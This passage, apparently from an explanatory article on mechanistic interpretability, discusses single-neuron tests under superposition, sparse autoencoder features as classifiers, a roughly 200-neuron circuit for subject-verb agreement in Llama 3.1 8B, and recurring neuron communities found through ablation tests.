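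The arrangement in the last row could also make a single-unit test misleading. Each neuron belongs to four pairs. Suppose a neuron is active whenever any of its four features is present, each feature is independently present on 4% of inputs, and an experimenter tests the neuron for one of them, cats. The neuron is active on every input with a cat and on 11.5% of the others (1 − 0.96³), so its accuracy on a balanced test set is 94%. But when cats appear on 4% of inputs, only 27% of the inputs that activate the neuron contain a cat.

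The neuron's score falls to 50% if every negative example contains one of its other three features. Requiring both neurons in the cat's pair to be active raises the share of cats among the selected examples from 27% to 76%. In the sparse-probing study, real neurons for phrases such as "social security" behaved similarly. A high score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds only to a rare concept.

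It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that the ReLU on the hidden layer doesn't help with this toy task. It only restricts how the network can store information, and the network avoids its effect where possible.

### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), one of the main reasons to prefer directions to single neurons is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without labels. If they find the features a model uses, a single autoencoder feature should be a good classifier.

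The evidence on labelled tasks is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on ordinary activations, mainly in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The features seemed to have an advantage when their probes could use every token of a text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also use every token. A study by Gallifant and colleagues was more favourable to the features, but it compared them only with last-token activations. The survey cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to this difference, since the studies also used different features and classifiers.

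Some tasks are too easy to show differences between methods. In one set of results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, nine scores for detecting spam all lie between 0.995 and 0.999. The corresponding scores for hate speech range from 0.61 to 0.81.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) made a comparison closer to the single-unit test. For each class of text, it used 600 labelled texts to select one autoencoder feature, then measured on 1,200 others how well that feature separated the class from the rest. It did the same with raw coordinates, which are directions from a standard matrix decomposition with no sparse training. The raw coordinates separated the classes better. This is evidence against the autoencoders, but it does not support single units, because the raw coordinates are not neurons.

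A feature may also do badly because it is too narrow for the label. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger autoencoders may learn narrower combinations of concepts, not just concepts that smaller ones missed. If an autoencoder has separate features for red triangles and red squares, neither will detect red well.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

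In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many autoencoder features a model needs for subject-verb agreement. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as an assistant, on four templates.

| Template | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
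| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each template, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs. They measured the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

A chosen set of neurons, which they call a *circuit*, has to pass two tests. For *faithfulness*, the researchers keep the circuit and fix every other neuron at its average activation. For *completeness*, they fix the circuit at its averages and keep everything else. Both results go on a scale where 0 means the verb score with all the neurons fixed and 1 means the intact model:

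(score in the test − score with all neurons fixed) / (score of the intact model − score with all neurons fixed)

Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the model with all neurons fixed scores 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the model without the circuit scores 0.6, its completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

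No one has run the second test on the sentiment unit in a working network. Other units with the same information, such as the random groups of 100 that mostly outperformed the sentiment unit, could keep the model working without the circuit, which would move completeness towards 1.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because of where researchers measured the neurons. A feed-forward layer in this model first computes 14,336 activations by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron. It then multiplies the activations by a matrix, the *output projection*, to get 4,096 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies treated these 4,096 numbers as the neurons.

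The projection spreads each neuron's contribution over the whole output. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its output weights begin 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4, it adds 0.6, −1.0 and 0.8 to the first three outputs and also changes most of the others. Preserving that one neuron's effect may require thousands of output numbers. Measuring before the projection made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar quality. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

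Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits at this stage. The rest of the gap came from the method for choosing neurons. Integrated gradients, the usual method, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging the slope of the verb score over several steps between two activations, and it can be noisy. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current input. For example, the model's activation function multiplies an input *z* by a factor σ(*z*). At *z* = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP treats 0.88 as a constant slope, so multiplying it by the input gives exactly the output. The true slope is 1.09, which would give 2.18.

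About 200 neurons selected with RelP came close to perfect on both tests, and a circuit of autoencoder features needed about as many features to do as well. The researchers used RelP only to select the neurons and ran both tests on the original model. They found a similar pattern in two Gemma-2 models and when they selected neurons without using the matching sentence of each pair.

The figure of about 200 neurons counts the same neuron at two word positions as two. The circuit excludes the attention layers, which can still carry grammatical number from word to word. The fixed neurons also still supply what the sentences in a dataset have in common. The circuit is therefore what the model needs to tell singular from plural in these templates, but it isn't everything the model needs to write the sentence.

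Even so, this group is much larger than the LSTM's two number units. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and encode the noun's number. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, neurons in the final layers affect the form of the verb. Automatically written descriptions of some other neurons in the circuit mention Chinese names or the word "Times", so a search for neurons that look grammatical could easily have missed them.

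Arora and colleagues also used labels to look for neurons involved in addition. They gave the assistant version of the model 10,000 problems and measured how well each neuron's estimated effect on the answer separated answers ending in a given digit from all other answers. For each of the ten digits, some neuron had an area under the curve of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, which is equally informative. These neurons might do worse in an ordinary threshold test on their activations, because the estimated effect depends partly on which answer the model is about to give.

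Single neurons can have large effects in this model. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers scaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23. For most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Groups of neurons that recur across texts

All these searches start with a behaviour that a researcher has named. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked first for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together, then studied what each group does.

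1. They ran the model on ten million pieces of text and, for each, scored every neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, much as Yin and colleagues did with code.
2. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than chance would predict.
3. An algorithm divided this network of links into groups, which they call *communities*, at several levels of detail. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
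4. They tested the groups on another ten million texts.

The tests measure how far an ablation changes the model's prediction for the next token, using the *KL divergence*:

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a token's original probability, *q* is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 if nothing changes. If two words start at 90% and 10%, a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.04, and swapping their probabilities gives 1.76.

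A group explains a set of layers on a given text if it passes three tests. Removing the group must change the prediction substantially (by at least 0.7). Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers must also change it substantially, because otherwise the layers don't matter. Keeping only the group must leave the prediction nearly unchanged (a change of at most 0.2). The last two tests leave in place a few "always on" neurons that are important on more than a fifth of texts.

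One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". There is one neuron in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14, and those six layers contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 texts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group mattered there.

| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
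| Keep the six neurons and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| Keep only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Remove only the six neurons | 4.99 |

Removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. Removing only the group did more damage than removing the group along with nearly every other neuron in those layers, perhaps because the other neurons, when left in place, make other words more likely.

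No single neuron in the group of six is necessary. With the rest of the six layers switched off, removing any one of these neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07 on texts where the group had passed the tests. The strongest neuron alone gave 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed, and adding a specific second neuron lowered it to 0.07. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

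The method found thousands of groups, including ones for closing brackets, choosing "is" or "are" after "there", and adding numbers. But on 89.7% of the test texts, no group explained any layer. Some of the successes on the other 10.3% were due to chance. In a smaller run, groups with shuffled members covered about 3% of texts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. When the researchers required one group to explain at least 12 layers, coverage fell to 3.3%.

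The unexplained texts may depend on more widely distributed codes, or the method may have missed the relevant neurons. The method examines only the last token, so it cannot find groups that work across several words. At each level of detail, it assigns every neuron to just one group, although a neuron in superposition should belong to several. Common behaviours are easier to find because they appear in more of the texts, so the groups found so far may not be typical of how the model works.
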